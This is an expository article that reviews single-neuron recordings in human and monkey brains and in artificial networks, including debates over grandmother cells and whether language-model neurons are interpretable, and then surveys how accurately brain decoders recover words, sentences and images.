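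## Recordings of single neurons in brains and artificial networks

### Grandmother cells and gnostic neurons

If each concept has its own cell, recordings from that cell should show it firing only for that concept. Neuroscientists call such a cell a "grandmother cell", a name that began as a joke. Around 1969 the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT about a fictional surgeon who finds several thousand "mother cells" in the brain of Portnoy, the hero of a Philip Roth novel. The cells respond to a mother from any angle, in a photograph or a caricature, and the surgeon cures Portnoy's obsession with his mother by removing them all. Textbooks later used the grandmother cell mainly to contrast with distributed codes.

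The neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar in *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967). Brain damage sometimes leaves a patient unable to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, but still able to recognise others. Konorski inferred that each familiar thing has its own "gnostic neurons", and that the neurons for each kind of thing are grouped in their own area of the brain. He allowed for several such neurons per thing.

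Researchers soon found cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys that fire for hands or for faces, but few of them fit Konorski's description. Even the most selective face cells usually also respond, more weakly, to many other faces. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, explained this by treating each face as a point in a space with many axes. Each cell's firing rate rose in proportion to the face's position along one line through that space. Two faces that look quite different therefore produce the same response in a cell if they have the same position on its line. Identifying which face the monkey saw required the responses of about 200 cells. A researcher who tested one of these cells with only ten faces might well have concluded that it was dedicated to the face that made it fire most.

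### Concept cells in epilepsy patients

The best evidence for something like a grandmother cell comes from people. When drugs fail to control epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes for a week or so to find where the seizures start, and fine wires at the tips can record single cells. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from eight such patients, taken in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus.

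In the morning the team showed each patient about 90 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, and noted which ones made a cell fire. Later that day they showed several pictures of each person or thing that had drawn a response. They recorded 993 units, some single cells and others small groups of cells whose signals they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to one person or thing across different pictures of it.

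A unit in one patient's hippocampus fired for every picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not for pictures of her with Brad Pitt, and hardly at all for other faces. Another unit fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in her Catwoman mask, and the written words "Halle Berry". The written name is the best test of whether a unit responds to a concept, because it shares no visual features with a face. But only eight of the 132 responsive units fired for both a picture and the matching name, so the famous examples are not typical.

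The team later called these "concept cells" and suggested that they matter more for forming memories than for recognising people. The cells fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, which is late for recognition. The patient H.M., who lost most of the hippocampus on both sides, could still recognise people he had known before his operation. So a concept cell may carry information about Halle Berry that the brain uses to remember an encounter with her, while the knowledge of who she is lies mostly elsewhere.

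### Why one picture in a hundred is weak evidence

A cell that fires for only one of 100 pictures may not be dedicated to the person in that picture, because nobody has tested it on the thousands of other people and things the patient knows. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo et al., 2006) estimates from the number of responses in such recordings that a typical cell responds to about half a percent of things. If an adult can recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object, a typical cell would respond to between 50 and 150 of them.

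Suppose a patient knows 20,000 things and a cell responds to a random 100 of them. If researchers show 100 pictures of different things the patient knows, the cell has a 61 percent chance of responding to none, a 30 percent chance of responding to exactly one, and a 9 percent chance of responding to more. Among such cells that respond to any picture, more than three quarters will therefore respond to exactly one, although each would also respond to 99 other things.

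The recordings also make it very unlikely that each concept has just one cell. The medial temporal lobe has roughly a billion neurons. If only one of them responded to each concept, researchers who recorded 1,000 cells and showed 100 pictures would expect to find a cell that responded to any of the pictures about once in 10,000 experiments. If half a percent of the neurons respond to each concept, that is five million cells per concept. These cells cannot all respond to only one concept, because 20,000 concepts would then need 100 billion cells. The half-percent estimate is probably too high, because researchers choose pictures that the patient is likely to know well and electrodes miss cells that rarely fire. But even if the true figure were ten times lower, each cell would respond to about ten concepts.

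Further tests on the same cells support this. The day after the first recording, the Jennifer Aniston unit also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. Another cell fired for both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web in the human brain*, De Falco and colleagues (2016) found that when a cell responds to several things, the patient tends to regard them as related. By the definitions used here, this code is both sparse and distributed. But it is easier to read than a code in which each cell responds to a random set of things, because someone who saw the Aniston unit fire could reasonably guess that the patient was thinking about *Friends*.

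### Single cells and the meaning of words

Pictures of celebrities test a narrow range of concepts. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of patients who listened to sentences while awake for brain surgery. They sorted the words into nine groups by meaning, such as food, animals and actions. Of 133 cells, 19 responded selectively to the meanings of words, and 16 of those preferred a single group. The cells distinguished "sun" from "son", so they were not just responding to sounds. Their selectivity dropped when the patients heard the same words in lists instead of sentences.

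These groups are much broader than a single concept. A cell that fires more for food words could help an observer tell that a sentence is about food, but not whether it is about cheese or soup. Because the researchers chose the groups, a cell that responds to a different category, such as "things one can hold", might look like a food cell.

Franch and colleagues (2025), in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, recorded hundreds of hippocampal cells while patients listened to stories. Individual cells responded to words from several unrelated categories, and the pattern of activity across many cells reflected a word's meaning. Words with similar meanings in context tended to produce similar patterns, but for the most similar words the relation reversed, perhaps because this helps the brain distinguish near-synonyms. These cells look far less like grandmother cells than the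 Aniston unit does, though it was found in the same part of the brain.

Part of the difference probably comes from how researchers chose the cells and stimuli. In the picture experiments, they first looked for a cell that responded strongly and then tested it further, which favors the most selective cells. In the story experiment, they used whatever cells the electrodes reached and whatever words the story contained.

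The two kinds of experiment also seem to give different results about context. Rey and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, found that cells responded to a familiar person in much the same way in different stories. These results may be compatible, since Halle Berry is the same person in every story, while the meaning of "bank" depends on the sentence. If so, an observer might be able to recognise the same person in new situations from the same cells, but would need to know the sentence to interpret a cell's response to an ordinary word.

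### The case for local codes

Some researchers still think the brain uses local codes widely. Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, counts a code as local if one cell's activity has a meaning that can be read without knowing what the other cells are doing. A cell that fires for a vertical edge meets this test, as does one that fires for a category. Much of the evidence comes from cortical columns, which are groups of neighbouring cells with similar preferences. For example, of 614 cells that preferred one direction of motion, 55 percent responded to it regardless of the moving object's colour, shape, length or orientation. Roy argues that the columns let the brain compare an input with many stored features at once, and that a distributed code would be too slow for this.

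The psychologist James McClelland, a leading advocate of distributed codes, questioned why even a familiar concept should have dedicated cells. He could recognise the type of chicken he had bought the previous evening, but doubted that his brain had dedicated cells for every such category. Roy answers that recordings have found single cells that respond to abstract categories. Those recordings show that we can identify what some cells respond to, but not that each category has its own cells.

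One of the studies that Roy relies on supports the opposing view. Keiji Tanaka found columns in the monkey's temporal cortex for fairly complex shapes, such as stars, but concluded that most cells there respond to features of objects, so the brain needs a combination of cells to represent a whole object. The columns may therefore be local codes for shapes and together form a distributed code for a whole object, such as a dog.

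The claim that there is no evidence for distributed codes also depends on how "distributed" is defined. Roy counts only dense codes, in which a large share of the cells take part in each concept, and excludes sparse ones. If a code counts as distributed when each cell takes part in many concepts, the estimate of 50 to 150 concepts per cell is evidence for a distributed code.

### The cat-and-car neuron

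Artificial networks remove the sampling problem, because a researcher can test every neuron on millions of inputs. Interpreting the results has been harder. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. One of the network's neurons responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts, and it became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron.

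The usual explanation was superposition, in which cats and cars share a neuron because they rarely appear together. Many other pairings would have worked about as well. Someone who knew only that the neuron was active could not tell whether the input contained a cat or a car, and studying that neuron for longer would not help.

Nick Cammarata, one of the people behind this example, rejected that reading in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that the neuron responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's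 face.

The dobermann is useful evidence because a neuron for animal faces ought to respond to it. But it is easy to find something in common between two pictures after the fact, and according to a revision to the essay on 30 October, the neuron does still detect cats and cars. A researcher could distinguish between the two readings by showing the neuron plain V shapes and cats whose faces do not form a V. The choice of label also determines what counts as an error, as it did with the face area and the electrical sockets. Responding to a pool table is a mistake for a "cat or car" neuron but correct for a V-shape neuron.

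Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to mix meanings are the result of "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job during training and then adds others that grow out of it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another example from Cammarata's essay, a neuron that fired mostly for "pr" but also for strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they contained "pr" words.

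Retraining InceptionV1 gave stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. The essay also describes versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If unrelated things shared a neuron because the network lacked room, the small versions should have had many such neurons. Instead, they had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specific ones. This is a problem for superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1, though a network that classifies photographs may have less to store than one trained on much of the internet.

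### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

The essay's main figures for language models come from samples and preliminary audits. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata and AI tools examined a random 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and judged that about 70 percent had one main meaning. Cammarata estimates that in the newer Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

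A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In many recent models, each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input, and the product can be strongly positive or negative. The neuron then scales a fixed vector by that product and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input. A positive activation adds the vector and a negative one subtracts it, so the two signs can do different jobs. A neuron that was positive for Colorado and negative for tax law would count as two poles with one job each, although an observer who ignored the sign would call it polysemantic. If 90 percent of poles had only one job, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, then both poles would have only one job in 81 percent of neurons.

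In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. As thezvi points out, that figure is not directly comparable with the new figure of 90 percent. The two figures concern different models, and the first counts neurons while the second counts poles. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, wrote a short explanation, and then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity word by word. Neurons counted as interpretable if the prediction scored above 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match with the real activity. The new figures record a judgment about whether the things that activate a neuron belong together.

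A neuron could easily pass the new test and fail the old one. Suppose it fires strongly for words about sailing, and weakly and irregularly for many other words. A person who looks at its strongest responses will say that it responds to one topic. The explanation "sailing" will predict the weak responses badly and may score below 0.7. GPT-2 XL was the same model in both years, so its rise from 1.7 to about 70 percent must come entirely from better tools and a different standard. Nobody has yet said how much comes from each.

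The 70 percent figure depends less on the sample size than on what counts as "one thing". With 500 neurons, chance alone would move the figure by about four points either way, while a stricter definition could move it much further. Cammarata accepts this and says the share depends on how far one looks into weak activations. For example, a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one meaning or three is partly subjective. The method can also make a large difference. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's responses into separate conditions and groups them by similarity, and one version found about five meanings per neuron in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

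### The technical paper and the objections

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the essay's promised technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. They grouped each neuron's activity by which earlier parts of the network caused it and how later parts used it. This is better than just collecting the texts that activate a neuron, because it considers how the network uses the activity as well as what information the activity carries. Most neurons had either one group or one that mattered far more than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

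They also tested whether written descriptions could predict what neurons do. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely mentions Colorado, and passages about Utah would be a harder one. They also deleted a neuron and put back activity simulated from its description, which undid 73 percent of the damage that their method could have undone. Descriptions also helped the team's AI agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which would have been hard if the descriptions had merely summarised old examples.

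Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and several of its examples still look polysemantic. The later paper partly addresses this criticism, because a description has to be fairly precise to predict a neuron's activity.

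Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without ever being sure they have the complete picture, according to Hindustan Times. A neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This is a familiar problem with distributed codes, in which meaning can depend on the combination of active neurons. This worry is harder to answer than his other one because testing every neuron separately would not reveal these combined roles, and even 100,000 neurons have about five billion pairs.

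The number of active neurons makes this worse. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations, the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published under the pseudonym inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. An outsider who wanted a full account of one token would have to read about twenty times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest.

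### What neurons contribute

A neuron that responds to several things may still have a single effect on the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's running total. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about a Gospel. In both cases it contributes "John", for John the Ripper and for the John of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires had not mentioned John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

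In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small sets of connected units that account for most of a model's behaviour on a particular task. Researchers had generally thought that circuits of neurons would be much larger than circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders. Using an improved measure of each neuron's contribution, Arora and colleagues found that the two kinds were equally small and equally faithful to the model's behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring sparse autoencoder features. It does not settle whether the neurons have the meanings that researchers give them, because a small circuit can still contain neurons that nobody understands.

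Neurons are not the best units in every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with its principal components, the directions in which its activity vectors vary most. The principal components gave a more complete account of the network and were easier for people to understand. This result is compatible with Cammarata's view that poor design made early networks messy, but it means researchers have to check each network separately.

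Even if the neurons in a modern language model were readable, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running total that passes between layers, but not in the neurons that read from that total and add to it. Linsefors argues that the need to save space is much greater in the running total, and that overlapping features everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, a researcher could often learn what a neuron does by studying it alone, but would still have to search for directions to read what the layers pass to one another.

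## Decoding words, images and ideas from brain activity

Recordings of a human brain either cover few cells or combine the signals of thousands, so attempts to read thoughts from brains rely mainly on decoders, models that turn brain activity into text or pictures. Decoders can now produce approximate versions of what people hear, see, type or silently say to themselves, but they do much worse with thoughts that no experimenter has prompted.

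### How researchers build a decoder

To build a decoder, researchers first record brain activity while they know what the person is perceiving or doing. Functional MRI locates activity to within a few millimetres but tracks it only over seconds, because it relies on changes in blood flow, which are slow. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Both track changes over milliseconds but mix signals from large areas. Implanted electrodes avoid much of this mixing but require surgery.

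The researchers then fit either a decoding model, which predicts the content from the activity, or an encoding model, which predicts the activity from the content. To decode with an encoding model, they predict the activity that each candidate word would produce and choose the word whose predicted activity is closest to the recording. Finally, they test the model on recordings they did not use to fit it, ideally with words or pictures that were not in the training data.

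Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, used an encoding model. They described each noun by how often it occurs near 25 verbs, such as "eat", "push" and "ride", in a trillion-word collection of text. Their model predicted the activity of voxel v for word w as

y_v = Σ_i c_vi f_i(w),

where f_i(w) is the word's score for verb i, and c_vi is a weight, learned from the scans, for how strongly that verb's score affects the voxel. "Celery" scores 0.84 for "eat", so a voxel with a large weight for "eat" should be active when someone thinks about celery.

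Nine people viewed 60 nouns with matching pictures, six times each. Researchers trained a separate model for each person on 58 of the nouns, used it to predict brain scans for the other two, and checked whether they could match the two predictions to the two real scans. The models succeeded 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 62 percent when both nouns came from the same category, such as celery and corn, which means much of the models' success came from telling broad categories apart. But they had learned more than a list of categories, because they still scored 70 percent when the researchers removed every word in the test words' categories from training.

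A longer list of possible answers makes the task much harder. When Mitchell and colleagues ranked 1,001 candidate words for each scan, the correct word was above 72 percent of the list on average. That is better than chance, but about 280 words still ranked higher.

### Combining brain data with a language model

Many later decoders narrow down the candidates with a language model, which estimates how likely each word is given the words before it. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine this estimate with the brain data. If b is the recorded activity and w is a candidate word, then

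P(w | b) = P(b | w) P(w) / Σ_v P(b | v) P(v).

Here P(b | w) is the probability of the brain activity b if the word were w, P(w) is the probability the language model gives w without the brain data, and the sum runs over all candidate words v.

Suppose someone is listening to a story and the decoder has reached "The dog buried its". To keep the arithmetic short, assume there are only three candidates for the next word.

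| Word | P(b given word) | P(word) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bone | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 74% |
| stone | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 13% |
| phone | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 13% |

If all three words were equally likely beforehand, "phone" would be the most probable word from the brain data alone, at 55 percent. Adding the language model changes the answer to "bone", because the model gives "bone" 17 times the probability of "phone", while the brain activity was only three times as probable for "phone" as for "bone". This will usually improve accuracy, because stories about dogs burying bones are more common. But if the dog in this story did bury a phone, the language model has replaced the right word with a more predictable one.

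A fluent, plausible sentence is therefore weak evidence that every word in it came from the brain. Researchers can check by giving the same system random activity, or activity from a different moment, and measuring how much worse its output gets. *Brain-CLIPLM*, an EEG study of people reading, reports decoding information specific to each sentence beyond what its language model would supply. The team doubts that EEG carries enough information to recover the full wording, so they decode only keywords and have a language model write the sentence around them.

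### The gist of a story

The best-known decoder of continuous language came from Alexander Huth's team at the University of Texas at Austin in 2023. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) reports that the team scanned three people with functional MRI while each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories, and built a separate decoder for each person. The team then tested the decoders on new stories. When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet".

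The output here was free text, so the number of possible answers was enormous, and the decoder rarely recovered the exact words. Matuschak (2023) notes that the preprint gave word error rates of 0.92 to 0.94. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the original, so by this measure the decoder got nearly all of them wrong. The measure is too harsh for a system designed to recover meaning, since it counts "learn to drive" as wrong when the original was "driver's license". Judging the gist by eye is too generous, because readers tend to notice the phrases that fit. The team also used several automatic measures, on which the decoder did much better than chance.

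These results concern perception, since the participants were listening. The team also asked them to imagine telling one of five short stories and could identify which one from the decoder's output. This is closer to reading thoughts, but the researchers only had to choose among five stories they already knew. The decoders also produced rough descriptions of events in silent films, which suggests that they had captured meaning as well as the sounds of words.

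Participants could stop the decoder from reproducing the story they were hearing by naming and imagining animals, or by telling themselves a different story. Someone who is busy imagining animals is hardly thinking about the story, so the decoder may have been tracking the person's attention correctly when it lost the story. People often cite this result as reassurance about privacy, along with the finding that a decoder trained on one person failed on another, but a better decoder might have produced the names of the animals.

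### Imagined speech and typing

Implanted electrodes allow much greater accuracy. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex, which controls movement, in four people who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease (ALS) or a stroke. Imagining a word produced a pattern of activity much like that produced by trying to say it aloud, but weaker.

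The team then asked three of the participants to imagine saying sentences that appeared on a screen, and decoded the sentences in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14, 24 and 33 percent. For the two participants who tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, the rates ranged from 26 to 54 percent. The decoded speech was intended, because the participants were silently saying particular words for the system to decode.

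To study uninstructed inner speech, the team showed one participant three arrows and had her reproduce the sequence with a joystick. While she was remembering the arrows, the team could decode all three positions better than chance from a speech area of the motor cortex. Decoding was no better than chance when she had only one arrow to remember or had to copy a three-line drawing. She was probably repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. A second participant showed a weaker effect.

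Two participants also counted coloured shapes in a grid, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. A normal language model could have produced this rise by itself, because "three" often follows "two", so the team used one that ignored the previous word, although it could produce only numbers. The same analysis of imagined sentences showed no rise, so there is fairly good evidence that the decoder was picking up silent counting.

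When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think freely about something, such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish, though more words than when participants tried to clear their minds. The team did not publish the output because they could not tell whether it matched what the participants were thinking. They also tested a lock that kept the decoder off until the user imagined a keyword. It worked correctly 98.75 percent of the time with one participant.

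Meta's researchers have tried to decode intended language without surgery. For *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026, Jarod Lévy and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 35 people as they typed. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives a character error rate of 29 percent with MEG and 65 percent with EEG. The team has released the recordings on Hugging Face without identifying details.

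A second version decoded whole sentences more accurately. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each and collected 22,000 typed sentences. The average word error rate was 39 percent, and for the best participant, half of the sentences had at most one wrong word. Part of the improvement came from a language model that the team had trained further on brain data. The model uses context to guess the intended sentence, much as a phone suggests the next word (The Next Web, 2026).

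These systems can also use timing, because when recordings are lined up with each keystroke or word, the spacing between them may reveal part of the text. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG data with artificial signals that kept only the arrangement of the time windows. For Meta's first typing decoder, accuracy on new data fell from 34.9 to 6.8 percent, where chance was 3.45 percent, or one in 29 characters. (This measure counts rare letters as heavily as common ones, so it is not comparable with the error rates above.) Timing therefore explains very little of that result, although a whole-word decoder given the same kind of artificial signals did clearly better than chance.

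A more basic objection is that typing involves moving the fingers. A decoder could recover the letters of "dog" from the brain activity behind those movements, without any information about dogs. This would not matter to a paralysed person who wanted to communicate, but it means that a decoder's accuracy at recovering typed text does not show that it is decoding concepts.

### Silent reading

Reading involves no speech or typing and lets researchers collect a great deal of data. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, recorded one person reading Sherlock Holmes stories for about 49 hours, one word at a time, through 19 electrodes on the scalp. They trained a network to turn about half a second of EEG into a vector like the one a language model uses for the word on the screen. They then measured how often the right word was among the ten best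 matches in pools of 512 word presentations.

Common words would often reach the top ten by luck, so the researchers subtracted the score they got after shuffling the EEG recordings. The version that used no context beat this baseline by 7.5 percentage points when the candidates all came from the same passage. The signal is therefore real but weak, and most words stayed unidentified.

A version that used context gained 19.8 points on candidates from different passages. But 5.9 of those points remained when the researchers replaced each recording with another from the same passage, so they reflected which passage the person was reading rather than which word. The topic of a passage is much easier to decode than its individual words.

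The decoder may also have relied on how the words looked. To prevent this, the researchers randomly varied the colour, size, spacing and font, using 37 fonts. Removing four electrodes near the visual areas at the back of the head still cut the gain by about a third. Long words also usually look longer than short ones, even when the font changes. Marquardt and colleagues plan to compare reading with listening, which would help separate meaning from appearance, because a word means the same thing in both but reaches the brain through different senses.

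Accuracy rose as they added data, with no sign of levelling off. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, found the same in a much larger group of 723 people, who together read or heard five million words. MEG worked better than EEG, and reading was easier to decode than listening. More data will probably improve all of these decoders. The Sherlock Holmes figures are likely somewhat too high, because the researchers chose their best models using the same data they scored them on.

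### Describing what someone sees or remembers

Unlike decoders of what people read, the decoders in *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) used functional MRI recordings of six people watching short, silent videos. Other people had written 20 captions for each video, and a language model turned the captions into vectors that capture their meaning. Horikawa trained linear decoders to predict these vectors from brain activity.

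The next step turned a predicted vector back into text. The program began with a meaningless placeholder. In each round, a second language model suggested words to add or replace, and the program kept the candidates whose vectors were closest to the one decoded from the brain. After 100 rounds, the result usually read like a caption. These descriptions were accurate enough to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1 percent by chance.

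Horikawa then applied the same decoders to people who were recalling the videos. For the best participants, the descriptions picked out the right video nearly 40 percent of the time. This is one of the more impressive results in the field, because the decoders had learned only from brain activity during watching. However, a written prompt told each person which video to recall, and functional MRI is slow enough that activity from reading the prompt could overlap with activity from imagining the scene. Accuracy was lower while people were reading the prompts, and close to chance for most of them, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole result.

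The language models might have supplied the grammar, including the relations between things in the scene. To test this, Horikawa shuffled the words in the finished descriptions. The shuffled versions matched the brain data less well, so the brain data seem to contain some information about who did what. But most web videos show ordinary events, so a decoder that recovered only "dog", "man" and "bite" would usually get the order right by making the dog the biter. Horikawa acknowledges that nobody has tested the method on scenes such as a man biting a dog. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the structure comes from the brain.

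### Pictures and the image generator

Image generators can add even more than language models. *Brain-IT*, by Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, reconstructs photographs from functional MRI scans of people looking at them. One part of the system predicts the rough layout, and another predicts what the picture shows. Both predictions guide a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with a noisy image and removes the noise step by step.

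The system was trained on data from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over about a year. With only one hour of data from a new person, it can produce reconstructions that compete with those of earlier systems. Many closely resemble the originals, but some are convincing pictures of something the person had not seen. The Brighter Side of News' *New AI can reconstruct what you're looking at by reading brain activity* describes a dog in a bathtub that became a goat of similar colour and a cake that became three sandwiches.

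Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, argue that this problem affected earlier systems badly. Methods that had worked well on the Natural Scenes Dataset, the collection of scans that Brain-IT uses, performed worse on another dataset whose test pictures came from categories absent from training. The Natural Scenes photographs fall into a limited number of clusters, which the training and test pictures share. Shirakawa and colleagues concluded that many lifelike reconstructions may be mostly a mixture of sorting brain activity into familiar categories and inventing the details.

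A common way to score reconstructions makes this hard to notice. It tests whether a reconstruction is closer to the photograph the person saw than to another photograph chosen at random. Suppose the photographs fall into 20 equally common kinds, and a decoder identifies the kind perfectly but recovers nothing else. The generator then draws a typical beach, kitchen or giraffe. When the two photographs are of different kinds, which happens 95 percent of the time, the reconstruction will be closer to the right one. When they are of the same kind, it will be closer to the right one half the time. The decoder scores 97.5 percent without recovering any detail of a particular photograph.

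Brain-IT partly addresses this criticism because it predicts the layout separately instead of leaving it to the generator. It would be more convincing if it also worked on kinds of pictures missing from its training data. Even then, it would only be decoding what people see. Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity* quotes co-author Michal Irani as saying "We're not reading people's thoughts," and reports that Brain-IT can't reproduce memories or imagined scenes.

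### Decoding accuracy and what the brain uses

An accurate decoder can use information that the brain does not use, as the earlier example of motion in the visual cortex showed. The language studies have the same problem. Huth's team could recover most of the decoded word sequences from either of two separate brain regions. Horikawa still identified almost half of the viewed videos after leaving out the brain's main language areas. These results show that the information is widespread, but not which regions the person relied on to understand a story or recognise a scene.

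Accuracy also depends on the decoder. The decoder in Yang and Duan's *MEG2text* (2026) ranked the correct word in its top ten 64 percent of the time, averaged so that each word counted equally, which was about 17 percentage points better than an earlier system. In one comparison, accuracy rose when they changed only the rule for choosing a word and kept the features extracted from the brain data the same. A better score therefore does not necessarily mean that researchers have found a better representation in the brain.

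Even when a region uses the information, its content may differ from the label researchers give it. *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, 2022) discusses an example from the neuroscientists Kay and Naselaris. If a decoder can distinguish whether someone is watching an action film or a romantic comedy, that does not show that the brain region represents film genres, because action films contain more movement and the region may respond to that.

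Kunz and colleagues have some of the better evidence about whether the brain uses this activity. They asked the participant with the joystick to remember the arrows either in words or as a picture. The arrows and the hand movements were the same in both cases, but the speech area carried more information about the arrows when she used words. This links the activity to what she was doing mentally and not just to what she saw. The link is still a correlation. To show that the activity helped her remember, researchers would have to change it, for example by stimulating the area.

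### Criteria for mind reading

Rathkopf and colleagues define mind reading fairly broadly. Researchers read a mind when they discern mental content by using brain data alone to predict something about an experiment, provided the person isn't deliberately producing words or other agreed symbols for them to read. By this definition, neuroscientists have been reading minds since 2001, when they could tell whether someone was looking at a face or a house.

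The last condition excludes some of the most accurate decoders. Typing "dog" is a deliberate use of symbols, and so is imagining the word for a computer to write down. Rathkopf and colleagues explicitly rule out a device that detects the brain's commands to the speech muscles. Silent counting seems to qualify, because the participants did it for their own purposes.

They compare experiments by four criteria. Granularity is how finely the decoder distinguishes between possible contents. Generality is how much the test differs from the training. Independence from stimulus is how little the thought depends on what the experimenter presents. Independence from background knowledge is how little the prediction depends on what researchers already know. A fortune teller who asks about "someone called John" does badly on the last criterion, since most people know a John. They leave out accuracy because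 it can be compared only within one experimental design.

| Study and what it reads | Granularity: possible answers | Generality | Independence from stimulus | Independence from background knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues: perceived words and pictures | 2 or 1,001 words | New words and categories | Low | Medium: uses word statistics |
| Huth's team: heard and imagined stories | Free text if heard; 5 stories if imagined | New stories and silent films | Low if heard; medium if imagined | Low: relies on a language model |
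| Kunz and colleagues: intended inner speech, some uninstructed | 50 or 125,000 words | From attempted to inner speech | Medium; higher for counting | Low with the large vocabulary |
| Horikawa: viewed and recalled videos | 100 videos | New videos; from viewing to recall | Low if viewed; medium if recalled | Low: uses two language models |
| Lévy and colleagues: typing | 29 characters | Same task as in training | Medium: people act | Low: uses language statistics |
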